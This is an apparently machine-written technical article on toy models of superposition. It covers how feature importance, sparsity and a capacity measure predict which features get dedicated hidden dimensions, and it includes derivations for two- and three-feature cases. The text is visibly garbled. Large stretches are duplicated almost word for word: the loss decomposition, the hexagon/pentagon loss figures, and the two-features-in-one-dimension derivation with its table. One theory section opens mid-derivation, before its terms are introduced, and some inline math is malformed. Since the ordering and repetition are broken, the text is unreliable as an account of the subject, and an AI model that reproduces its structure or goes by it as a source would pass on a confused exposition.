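# Importance, sparsity and capacity allocation as predictors of dedicated dimensions in toy models

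## What it means for a feature to have its own dimension

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The length of the list it computes is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network might represent, such as whether an image contains a horizontal edge or whether a word refers to Martin Luther King. There are usually far more features than a layer has dimensions, so some may get a dimension to themselves, some may share dimensions, and some may not be represented at all.

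Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. A layer is much easier for them to read if each feature has its own dimension than if features share dimensions. But nobody has a list of the features inside a real network, so researchers can't look up how a layer divides its space. They therefore build *toy models*, which are tiny networks trained on made-up data. They choose the features in that data and set each one's *sparsity* (how rarely it occurs) and *importance* (how much it matters). In these models, the two settings largely predict which features get their own dimension.

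### The toy model

Most of this work starts from a model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced while working at Anthropic and Harvard. Its input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. For each input the experimenter sets $x_i$ to zero with probability $S_i$, and otherwise draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. $S_i$ is the sparsity of feature $i$, and $p_i = 1 - S_i$ is its firing probability, the chance that it is active. Usually all features have the same sparsity $S$. At $S = 0$ the features are *dense*, meaning that every one is active on every input; at $S = 0.99$ each turns up once in a hundred inputs. (The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, as Elhage and colleagues admit; they think an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural.)

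The network squeezes these $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to get the originals back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $h$ is the hidden layer. Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the *embedding vector* of feature $i$. It gives the direction and length with which that feature enters the hidden layer, so $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$. To read the features back out, the model multiplies $h$ by the transpose of $W$, which takes the dot product of $h$ with each $w_i$. It then adds a bias $b_i$ to each result and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the model uses $W$ for both steps, it is clear which hidden direction belongs to which feature.

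Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ of feature $i$ is a multiplier on its squared error. It represents how useful the feature would be in a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, while other features help very little. Only the ratios between importances matter, because doubling all of them doubles the loss without changing the best $W$.

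It helps to write out a single output. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split it like this:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, the error that other active features cause because their embedding vectors overlap with $w_i$. Three things can happen to a feature.

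Training may drop a feature, setting $w_i = 0$. Nothing about the feature then reaches the hidden layer, so the best the model can do is set the bias to the feature's average value (here $p_i/2$) and output that for every input.

A feature may get a *dedicated dimension*, meaning that its embedding vector $w_i$ is at right angles to every other embedding vector. The dot products between $w_i$ and the other vectors are then all zero, so with $|w_i| = 1$ and no bias the output is exactly $x_i$, whatever values the other features take.

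A feature may instead share dimensions with others. In that case $w_i$ is nonzero but overlaps with other embedding vectors, which causes some interference. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called *superposition*. Prieto and colleagues apply the term to a set of features only if the vectors overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

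### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows all three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with $n = 5$ features of different importance and $m = 2$ dimensions at several levels of sparsity. The model has ten weights and five biases.

When features are dense, the model gives each of the two most important features its own dimension, at right angles to the other, and does not represent the remaining three. A version of the model without the ReLU does the same at every level of sparsity, because in a linear model the interference from an extra feature always increases the loss at least as much as representing that feature reduces it.

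At 80% sparsity the four most important features are all present, but the fifth is still missing. The four form two *antipodal pairs*, each made up of two features that point in opposite directions along one line. To see how two features can share a line, suppose that $w_2 = -w_1$ with length 1 and that only feature 1 is active, at 0.6. Reading along $w_1$ gives the correct value, 0.6. Reading along $w_2$ gives −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0, also the correct value. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. If they are at 0.6 and 0.5, the hidden layer holds only their difference, and the outputs are 0.1 and 0. With dense features this happens on every input. At 80% sparsity both features in a given pair are active on 4% of inputs ($0.2^2$), and at 90% on 1%.

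At 90% sparsity, the model represents all five features as a regular pentagon, including one that the pairs had no room for, but the interference is harder to remove than with the pairs. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart, so their dot product is about +0.31, and ReLU doesn't remove positive interference. A feature at full strength therefore adds about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours even when nothing else is active. A negative bias can remove some of this interference, but it also shrinks the true signal, and training compensates by lengthening the vectors.

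Sparsity controls how often features are active at the same time, and therefore how much sharing a dimension increases the loss. The loss weights each feature's errors by its importance, which determines which features go without their own dimension when there are too few.

### Capacity: how much of a dimension a feature has

"Shares a dimension" is vague, and it would be nice to have a number. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as

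$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A dropped feature would give 0/0, and they set its capacity to 0. Otherwise $C_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when $w_i$ is at right angles to every other vector. A dedicated dimension is a capacity of 1.

Elhage and colleagues had already defined a "dimensionality" $D_i$ that looks different, with $\hat w_i$ standing for $w_i$ scaled to length 1. It is the same quantity, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Multiply top and bottom by $|w_i|^2$:

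$$D_i = \frac{|w_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = C_i$$

For vectors of length 1 the numerator is 1, and the arithmetic is short:

| Arrangement | Dot products with the other vectors | Capacity of each feature | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector at right angles to all others | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | 1 (one dimension) |
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 (one dimension) |
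| Triangle | −1/2 twice | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 | 2 (two dimensions) |
| Pentagon | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 | 2 (two dimensions) |

The last column is no accident. Capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions:

$$\sum_i C_i \le m$$

Scherlis and colleagues prove this. One of their proofs uses the $n \times n$ matrix $W^\top W$, which contains all the dot products $w_i \cdot w_j$. If we scale row $i$ of this matrix to length 1, $C_i is the square of the row's $i$-th entry. All the rows lie in a subspace of dimension at most $m$, because $W$ has only $m$ rows. For any unit vector in a subspace, the square of the $i$-th entry is at most the squared length of the projection of the $i$-th coordinate unit vector onto that subspace, so this bounds $C_i$. Those squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace over all $n$ coordinates, so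 the $C_i$ sum to at most $m$.

The features therefore share a limited total capacity, which is 2 in the five-feature example. The dense solution gives two features a capacity of 1 and the other three 0, the antipodal solution gives four features 1/2 and the fifth 0, and a regular pentagon gives all five 2/5. At most $m$ features can have a dedicated dimension, and if $m$ of them do, all the others have zero capacity. The same paper derives a rule for allocating capacity by comparing how much the loss would fall if each feature received a little more.

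Features can share a dimension unevenly. If two features point in opposite directions along one line, with lengths 1 and 2, their capacities are 1/5 and 4/5. Features also don't always use all the available capacity. For example, two unit vectors in a plane at 45° to each other have capacity 2/3 each, which adds up to 4/3 out of a possible 2.

Capacity measures the geometry of the embedding vectors, not how well the model recovers each feature. When the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between $x_i$ and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. If a feature has half a dimension, a linear readout along its own direction therefore accounts for half of its variance. A ReLU readout can account for much more. For an antipodal pair of features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues calculate that it accounts for a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each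 feature's variance, which is 89% at a firing probability of 0.1 and 99% at 0.01. Half a dimension is therefore nearly as good as a whole one if the features are rare enough.

### A dimension is not a neuron

In the toy model, a dedicated dimension is not the same as a single number in the hidden layer $h$ that belongs to one feature.

Take a trained model and rotate its hidden space, which means replacing $W$ with $RW$ for some rotation matrix $R$. Rotations satisfy $R^\top R = I$, so

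$$(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W$$

Rotating all the embedding vectors together leaves every output and the loss unchanged, because the output depends on $W$ only through $W^\top W$. The dot products between embedding vectors also stay the same, and so do the capacities, but the individual numbers in $h$ change. For example, suppose two features have embedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each entry of $h$ responds to one feature. Rotating them by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The vectors are still at right angles and each feature still has its own dimension, but both entries now respond to both features. Since the loss is identical, minimizing it doesn't favor the arrangement with one feature per entry.

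Rotating the hidden space matters when an activation function acts on each hidden coordinate separately. ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but it leaves the vector unchanged if we first rotate it by 45°, to (1.41, 0). The axes therefore mean something, and the layer is said to have a *privileged basis*. Elhage and colleagues use the word *neuron* only for the axes of such a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the transformers behind today's language models contain both kinds of space: the blocks that apply an activation function to each coordinate have neurons, while the residual stream, the running total that all the blocks read from and add to, does not. Features can line up with neurons, but they don't have to. In toy models with neurons, Elhage and colleagues found both *monosemantic* neurons, which respond to a single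 feature, and *polysemantic* ones, which respond to several unrelated features.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that features share dimensions. Its features might overlap, or they might be orthogonal but not aligned with the neuron axes. Scherlis and colleagues illustrate both cases, which look the same from the neuron's responses alone. This is one reason *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

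The toy model uses the same matrix to write features into its hidden space and to read them out, so only rotations and reflections of that space leave its output unchanged. In real networks, the next layer can have its own weights, which can undo any invertible change of coordinates, including one that stretches space and changes the angles between directions. Whether two features are orthogonal then depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Scherlis and colleagues offer a second definition of capacity that such changes don't affect. It agrees with the first whenever the model uses all its available capacity, and they leave open which definition will prove more useful in realistic models.

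### What each kind of evidence can show

A calculation on paper can give the exact loss of a particular arrangement or, if the loss is simple enough, the best arrangement. The result holds for every network that meets the calculation's assumptions, but it doesn't show whether training will reach that arrangement. A calculation that compares only a few candidates will also miss the best arrangement if it isn't among them.

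Training experiments show which solutions gradient descent reaches, including ones nobody thought to list. But a run can get stuck at a poor solution, so when Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of one feature in a pentagon, they had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss to get clean results. An experiment's results also apply only to its own loss, data and activation function, and changing these can change the shapes that appear.

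The toy model's predictions are hardest to test in trained language models, which are the case people care about. The true features there are unknown, which Prieto and colleagues stress as a reason for using a controlled setting, so a researcher must estimate the features' directions before measuring how sparse or important each one is. If the result disagrees with the toy model, the theory may be wrong about that network, or the estimated features may not be the ones the network uses. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

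## Theory: the smallest cases worked out by hand

With two or three features, one can calculate the loss of each arrangement exactly and see when sharing a dimension has a lower loss than dropping a feature. The natural baseline is a model that never gains from sharing.

Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by how many features are active:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2}L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n$$

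Here $L_k$ adds up the average loss over every possible choice of $k$ active features. When nothing is active the correct output is zero everywhere, so $L_0 = \sum_i I_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2$, which penalizes positive biases. The interesting term is

$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i\big(x-\mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2x+b_i)\big)^2dx + \sum_{i\neq j}\int_0^1 I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j\,x+b_j)^2dx$$

The ReLU model's loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. When feature $i$ is the only active feature, it causes no error in output $j$ if $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative and $b_j$ is not positive.

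The ReLU changes how the loss from sharing a dimension depends on sparsity. In a linear model, a feature at 0.6 puts −0.6 on the output of its antipodal partner, and this happens whenever the feature is active, with probability $p$. The ReLU removes that error and leaves only the errors on inputs where both features are active, which have probability $p^2$. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so as $p$ shrinks, the loss from sharing falls faster than the loss from dropping.

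Positive interference adds to the loss, but accepting some of it can still be better than leaving a feature out. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derive a closed formula for the loss, biases included, in the extreme case where each input has exactly one active feature. For six equally important features in two dimensions, they get a loss of 0.0482 for a hexagon. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.0687 if the model outputs zero for that feature, or 0.0618 if it outputs the feature's average. The same formula gives 0.097 for two antipodal pairs with two features dropped, even though the model reconstructs the four paired features perfectly on such inputs.

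How much $L_1$ matters depends on $n$ as well as $p$. With two features and $p = 0.1$, exactly one feature is active on 18% of inputs and both are active on 1%. With a hundred features and the same $p$, about ten are active on average, and exactly one is active on only 0.03% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that features often interfere with just a few others, so $L_1$ is a better guide than one would expect from these percentages. Large $n$ still requires a different kind of calculation, which a later section covers.

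The minimum of two uniform values has density $2(1-t)$, so its square averages

$$\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac16$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which gives the pair a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$.

For $I \le 1$ the rival to sharing is dropping feature 2. Sharing wins when

$$\frac{(1+I)p^2}{6} < I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right)$$

Dividing by $p$ and multiplying by 12 turns this into $2(1+I)p < 4I - 3Ip$, or

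$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}\qquad (I\le1)$$

For $I \ge 1$ the rival is dropping feature 1, and the same steps give

$$p<\frac{4}{5+2I}\qquad (I\ge1)$$

| Importance of feature 2 | The pair shares when p is below | Above that, the model drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | feature 2 |
| 1 | 0.57 | either one |
| 10 | 0.16 | feature 1 |

The two ends of the table match because only the ratio of the importances matters. Equally important features share a dimension even if each is active on more than half of inputs. Features with a tenfold difference in importance must be much sparser to share, because sharing also causes errors in the more important feature, which could otherwise have the dimension to itself. Even a very unimportant feature can share if both features are sparse enough. For small $I$ the boundary is close to $p = 2I$, so a feature with a hundredth of the other's importance shares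 the dimension when $p$ is below about 0.02.

These formulas give a phase diagram, which shows the best arrangement at each importance and sparsity. The minimum loss is continuous across a boundary, but its slope jumps. At $I = 1$ and $p = 4/7$, the loss of the pair rises with $p$ at a rate of 0.38, while the loss from dropping a feature rises at a rate of 0.05. The best weights also jump, from $[1,-1]$ to $[1,0]$. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, using the term loosely to mean a discontinuous switch. Strictly, physicists define phase transitions in the limit of an infinitely large system.

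### Without the ReLU, only the top m features survive

Remove the ReLU from the toy model, so that $x' = W^\top W x + b$. Suppose the features are independent and equally sparse, write $v$ for the variance of each, and set every bias to its best value. The expected loss is then

$$L = v\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\Big]$$

Elhage and colleagues adapt this form from older work on linear networks and call the two sums *feature benefit* and *interference*. The benefit sum shrinks as the length of $w_i$ increases towards 1, and any overlap between vectors adds to the interference sum.

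Two features in one dimension show how benefit and interference trade off. Suppose feature 1 has length 1. Giving feature 2 a small length $\varepsilon$ lowers its benefit term by about $2I_2\varepsilon^2$, but the overlap adds error to both outputs, which raises the loss by $(I_1+I_2)\varepsilon^2$. The net change is about $(I_1-I_2)\varepsilon^2$, so representing feature 2 raises the loss if it is less important than feature 1.

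The general proof starts by multiplying row $j$ of $W^\top W$ by $\sqrt{I_j}$. The bracket above is the squared distance between this rescaled matrix and the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{I_1},\dots,\sqrt{I_n}$. The rescaled matrix has rank at most $m$, because $W$ has only $m$ rows. The closest rank-$m$ matrix to a diagonal one keeps the $m$ largest entries and replaces the others with zeros. A model reaches this minimum distance by giving each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension. Shi and colleagues use the same rank argument for equally important features. The argument also holds if the model reads out the features with a separate matrix instead of $W^\top$.

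Sparsity appears only in $v$, which multiplies the whole loss and so can't change the best $W$. Importance alone decides which features get a dimension. When importances tie, the solution isn't unique: with one dimension and two equally important features, embedding both with weight $1/\sqrt2$, which stores their sum, gives the same loss as storing either feature alone. (This odd solution comes back at the end of the section.)

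### Splitting the loss by how many features are active

With the ReLU back in place, no such simple formula covers every input. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by how many features are active:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2}L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the average loss over every possible choice of $k$ active features. When nothing is active the correct output is zero everywhere, so $L_0 = \sum_i I_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2$, which penalizes positive biases. The interesting term is

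$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i\big(x-\mathrm{ReLU}(|w_i|^2x+b_i)\big)^2dx + \sum_{i\neq j}\int_0^1 I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j\,x+b_j)^2dx$$

The ReLU model's loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. When feature $i$ is the only active feature, negative interference ($w_i \cdot w_j < 0$) causes no error in output $j$ if $b_j \le 0$.

The ReLU changes how the loss from sharing a dimension depends on sparsity. In a linear model, a feature interferes with its antipodal partner whenever it is active, which has probability $p$. With the ReLU, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$. Dropping a feature adds loss whenever that feature is active. So as $p$ shrinks, the loss from sharing falls faster than the loss from dropping.

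Positive interference adds to the loss, but accepting some of it can still give a lower loss than leaving a feature out. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed formula for the loss, biases included, in the extreme case where each input has exactly one active feature. For six equally important features in two dimensions, the formula gives a loss of 0.0482 for a hexagon. A pentagon, which leaves out the sixth feature, has a loss of 0.0687 if the model outputs zero for that feature, or 0.0618 if it outputs the feature's average. Two antipodal pairs, which leave out two features, have a loss of 0.097, even though the model reconstructs the paired features perfectly on these inputs.

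How much $L_1$ matters depends on $n$ as well as $p$. With two features and $p = 0.1$, exactly one feature is active on 18% of inputs and both are active on 1%. With a hundred features at the same $p$, about ten are active on average, and exactly one is active on only 0.03% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that features often interfere with only a few others, which makes $L_1$ a better guide than these percentages suggest. Large $n$ still needs a different calculation, which a later section covers.

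### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case with more features than dimensions is $n=2$, $m=1$. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance $I$, with the same $p$ for both. Elhage and colleagues compare three natural weight matrices: $[1, 0]$ drops feature 2, $[0, 1]$ drops feature 1, and $[1, -1]$ stores both as an antipodal pair.

Suppose the model drops feature 2. Feature 1 then comes through perfectly, and the best constant output for feature 2 is its mean, $p/2$. What remains is the variance of feature 2. The square of a uniform value averages 1/3, so the mean of $x_2^2$ is $p/3$, and the loss is

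$$I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right)$$

By the same argument, dropping feature 1 instead costs $p/3 - p^2/4$.

The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. The hidden layer then holds $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ is larger, the outputs are $x_1 - x_2$ and 0, so each output is too small by $x_2$. If $x_2$ is larger, each is too small by $x_1$. Either way, the error on each output is the smaller of the two values. The minimum of two uniform values has density $2(1-t)$, so its square averages

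$$\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac16$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which gives the pair a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$.

For $I \le 1$ the rival to sharing is dropping feature 2. Sharing wins when

$$\frac{(1+I)p^2}{6} < I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right)$$

Dividing by $p$ and multiplying by 12 turns this into $2(1+I)p < 4I - 3Ip$, or

$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}\qquad (I\le1)$$

For $I \ge 1$ the rival is dropping feature 1, and the same steps give

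$$p<\frac{4}{5+2I}\qquad (I\ge1)$$

| Importance of feature 2 | Sharing wins when p is below | Above that, the best option is to drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | feature 2 |
| 1 | 0.57 | either one |
| 10 | 0.16 | feature 1 |

The two ends of the table match because only the ratio of the importances matters. Two equally important features should share a dimension even if each is active on more than half of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, they must be much sparser to share, because sharing also causes errors on the more important feature, which could otherwise have the dimension to itself. However unimportant one feature is, the two should still share if they are sparse enough. For small $I$ the boundary is close to $p = 2I$, so a feature with a hundredth of the other's importance should share once $p$ falls below about 0.02.

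These formulas give a phase diagram, a map of which arrangement is best at each importance and sparsity. The best loss is continuous across a boundary, but its slope jumps. At the boundary point $I = 1$, $p = 4/7$, the loss rises with $p$ at a rate of 0.38 if the features are stored as a pair and 0.05 if one is dropped. The best weights also jump, from $[1,-1]$ to $[1,0]$. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change. They use "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous switch, whereas the technical sense requires an infinitely large system.

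The boundary's exact position depends on the distribution of feature values. Shi and colleagues work through the same case for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1. When both are on, they cancel and both outputs are wrong by 1, so sharing a dimension has an expected loss of $2p^2$. If the model outputs zero for a dropped feature, dropping has an expected loss of $p$, and sharing is better below $p = 1/2$. If it outputs the mean, as in the derivation above, the loss from dropping is only $p - p^2$ and the boundary falls to $p = 1/3$, compared with 0.57 for uniform values. The general shape of the map is probably more reliable than its numbers.

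### When one feature is rarer than the other

So far both features have had the same firing probability. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write the comparison in a form that doesn't require this. They start from $m$ features with a dimension each and add another feature that points in the opposite direction to one of them. The model gains the new feature's variance and loses something only when the two opposite features are active together. For independent features with small $p$, the gain is of order $p$ and the loss of order $p^2$. When features are equally important and sufficiently rare, an arrangement without shared dimensions is therefore not optimal for any $m < n$.

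Now add importances. Let the incumbent have importance 1 and firing probability $p$, and let the newcomer have importance $I$ and firing probability $q$. The two are active together with probability $pq$, so sharing beats dropping the newcomer when

$$\frac{(1+I)\,pq}{6}<I\left(\frac q3-\frac{q^2}4\right)$$

Every term contains a factor of $q$. Cancelling it leaves $p < I(4-3q)/(2+2I)$, and for a very rare newcomer this becomes

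$$p<\frac{2I}{1+I}$$

The newcomer's rarity has dropped out. A rarer newcomer is less useful, but it also disturbs the incumbent less often, and the two effects shrink in proportion. What matters is how often the incumbent is active and how important the newcomer is next to it. (Dropping the incumbent instead is no competition here, because the cost of doing so doesn't shrink with $q$.)

If the incumbent is active on 1% of inputs, a very rare newcomer is worth storing once its importance reaches about 0.5% of the incumbent's. This threshold rises to a third if the incumbent is active on half of inputs, and to 82% if it is active on 90%. An incumbent is therefore hard to share with if it is dense or much more important than the newcomer.

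In the linear model, by contrast, when frequencies differ, the rank argument holds with $I_j$ multiplied by the variance of feature $j$, so the model keeps the features with the largest products. A very rare feature has a tiny variance, so the model drops it unless its importance per occurrence is large enough to make up for its rarity. With a ReLU, the model can represent the same feature alongside a suitable one that it already represents.

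If there are several incumbents, pairing the newcomer with incumbent $j$ adds a loss of $(I_j+I)\,p_jq/6$, so the best partner is one that is both rare and unimportant. For example, suppose two incumbents have importance 1, one active on 50% of inputs and the other on 5%, and a very rare newcomer has importance 0.2. Sharing reduces the loss if $p_j(I_j+I)$ is below $2I$, which is 0.4 here. The product is 0.6 for the dense incumbent and 0.06 for the sparse one, so the newcomer should pair with the sparse incumbent, and the dense one keeps its own dimension.

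### Three features in two dimensions

With three features and two dimensions, a feature can also gain a dedicated dimension because the other two share one. Let features 1 and 2 have importance 1 and feature 3 have importance $I$, all with the same $p$. Since $W$ maps three inputs to two dimensions, it must send some direction in the input space to zero. Elhage and colleagues label their four candidate solutions by that direction. For example, if $W$ sends $[0,1,1]$ to zero, equal amounts of features 2 and 3 cancel, as in an antipodal pair.

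The losses follow from the two-feature case, taking all vectors to have length 1:

| Direction lost | Arrangement | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 0, 1] | Extra feature dropped | $I(p/3-p^2/4)$ |
| [1, 0, 0] | Feature 1 dropped, the other two dedicated | $p/3-p^2/4$ |
| [0, 1, 1] | Extra feature paired with feature 2 | $(1+I)p^2/6$ |
| [1, 1, 0] | Features 1 and 2 paired, extra feature dedicated | $p^2/3$ |

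As before, if the extra feature is less important than the others, it shares a dimension when $p$ is below $4I/(2+5I)$ and is otherwise best left out. But if it is more important, the best candidate always gives it its own dimension. Features 1 and 2 then share the remaining dimension when $p$ is below $4/7$, and one of them is left out when $p$ is above $4/7$. With two features and one dimension, a feature ten times as important as the other still had to share when $p$ was below 0.16. Here the more important feature never has to share, because the two less important features can share with each other. Whether a feature gets a dedicated dimension therefore depends on which other features could share one, as well as on its own importance and sparsity.

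Elhage and colleagues leave out a fifth candidate, losing $[1,1,1]$, which arranges the three features as a triangle with 120° between neighbours. Shi and colleagues note that this arrangement is perfect when one feature is active, and that it fails completely when all three are equally active, because the vectors then add up to zero. It is worth checking whether the omission matters. For equal importances, unit vectors and no biases, two active features in a triangle cost 1/8 on average, against 1/3 for an antipodal pair. But the triangle has three pairs that can collide instead of one. Adding the case with all three active, which costs 1/2, gives

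$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\frac18+p^3\cdot\frac12=\frac{3p^2}{8}+\frac{p^3}{8}$$

This is always more than $p^2/3$. Under these assumptions, one pair plus one dedicated dimension is slightly better than an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues call optimal for three equal features elsewhere in the paper.

### An exact calculation, and what the candidates miss

All these comparisons are between arrangements that somebody thought of in advance. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, avoided this for $n=2$, $m=1$ by deriving the exact expected loss as a function of the two weights, leaving out the biases. To handle the ReLU, McGrath integrated only over the inputs for which its argument is positive. One can then plot the whole loss surface and look for its minima.

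Many of the solutions resemble the candidates. But when sparsity is low and both features are important, McGrath found a minimum that was not among them, with $w_1 \approx w_2 \approx 1/\sqrt2$. The two features point the same way, and each output is roughly the average of both. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could be a solution when the features aren't correlated.

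Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, a set of conference slides, writes out the formulas for equal importances. Apart from flipping both signs, there are only two minima. One is the confused solution, at exactly $1/\sqrt2$ for both weights. The other is an antipodal pair $(a, -a)$ with

$$a^2=\frac{3+5S}{2(1+3S)}=\frac{8-5p}{8-6p}$$

Neither $[1,0]$ nor $[0,1]$ is a minimum at all.

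The antipodal pair's vectors are slightly longer than 1. When both features are active, the outputs are too small, and the extra length makes up for some of that, but it makes the output too large when only one is active. The antipodal pair becomes the better of the two minima when $p$ falls below about 0.582 ($S$ above 0.418). The candidate comparison gave a threshold of $4/7$, or about 0.571.

The two boundaries, 0.571 and 0.582, are close because the confused solution has the same loss as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. When both weights are positive, the input to the ReLU is never negative, so the model is effectively linear. The confused solution is therefore the tied linear solution from the start of this section, and its loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. The gap between the boundaries comes entirely from the length of the antipodal vectors.

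It also follows that the confused regime arises largely because the model has no biases. Without a bias, a model that drops feature 2 has to output zero for it, which gives a loss of $p/3$. Letting feature 1 leak into that output gives it a positive average, so the overlap partly substitutes for a bias. With biases, the confused solution has the same loss as dropping a feature when the importances are equal, and a higher loss when they are unequal, at least as long as the ReLU isn't clipping anything.

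The exact calculation omits the biases, and the comparison of candidates allows a bias for a dropped feature but fixes the weights in advance. If the unit-length pair beats dropping a feature, the comparison shows that dropping it isn't optimal. But the comparison can't show that dropping is optimal, because an arrangement missing from the list might be better. For $p$ between 0.571 and 0.582, for example, dropping a feature beats the unit-length pair, but the slightly longer pair beats both.

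On McGrath's surfaces, the switch between the antipodal and confused solutions appears to be discontinuous, but elsewhere the minimum moves smoothly through weight space as sparsity changes. McGrath uses this smooth movement to explain a blurry patch in the trained phase diagram, near where its three regions meet. Some settings have two separate minima, and close to a transition the better one can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches it. Training from random weights may then often end in the worse minimum.

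## Theory: sharing out dimensions by marginal benefit

The comparisons so far needed a list of candidate arrangements, which gets long once there are more than a few features. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat the $m$ dimensions as a budget of capacity and ask how a network should divide it among $n$ features. This resembles dividing a fixed sum of money among several projects, and it has the same kind of answer.

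### The allocation rule

Let $L(C_1,\dots,C_n)$ be the lowest loss the network can reach if its features have these capacities. (The capacities don't settle everything about the weights, so $L$ assumes that the rest, such as the biases, takes its best values.) The problem is then

$$\min_{C}\; L(C_1,\dots,C_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le C_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_i C_i\le m$$

The *marginal benefit* of feature $i$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature receives more capacity, $b_i=-\partial L/\partial C_i$.

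Take an allocation that spends the whole budget, and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ of capacity from feature $j$ to feature $i$. The loss changes by about $\varepsilon(b_j-b_i)$. If $b_i$ is larger than $b_j$, the move lowers the loss, so the allocation wasn't optimal. The exception is when the move is impossible, because feature $i$ already has a whole dimension or feature $j$ has no capacity to give up. So for any optimal allocation there is a common threshold $\lambda$ such that

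- $b_i\ge\lambda$ for every feature with a full dimension ($C_i=1$);
- $b_i=\lambda$ for every feature with a partial share ($0<C_i<1$);
- $b_i\le\lambda$ for every feature with nothing ($C_i=0$).

In general $b_i$ can depend on the capacities of all the features. Suppose for now that it depends only on $C_i$ and falls as $C_i$ grows (diminishing returns). The conditions then determine each feature's capacity for a given $\lambda$. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is above $\lambda$ even at capacity 1, and nothing if it is below $\lambda$ even at capacity 0. Otherwise it gets the share at which its marginal benefit equals $\lambda$. We find $\lambda$ by adjusting it until the shares add up to $m$.

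### Four features and two dimensions

Suppose the marginal benefit of giving a feature more capacity is $a(2-C)$, where $a$ is the feature's importance and $C$ is the capacity it already has. The marginal benefit falls from $2a$ when the feature has no capacity to $a$ when it has a full dimension. Suppose also that there are two dimensions to share among four features, with importances 6, 2, 2 and 0.5.

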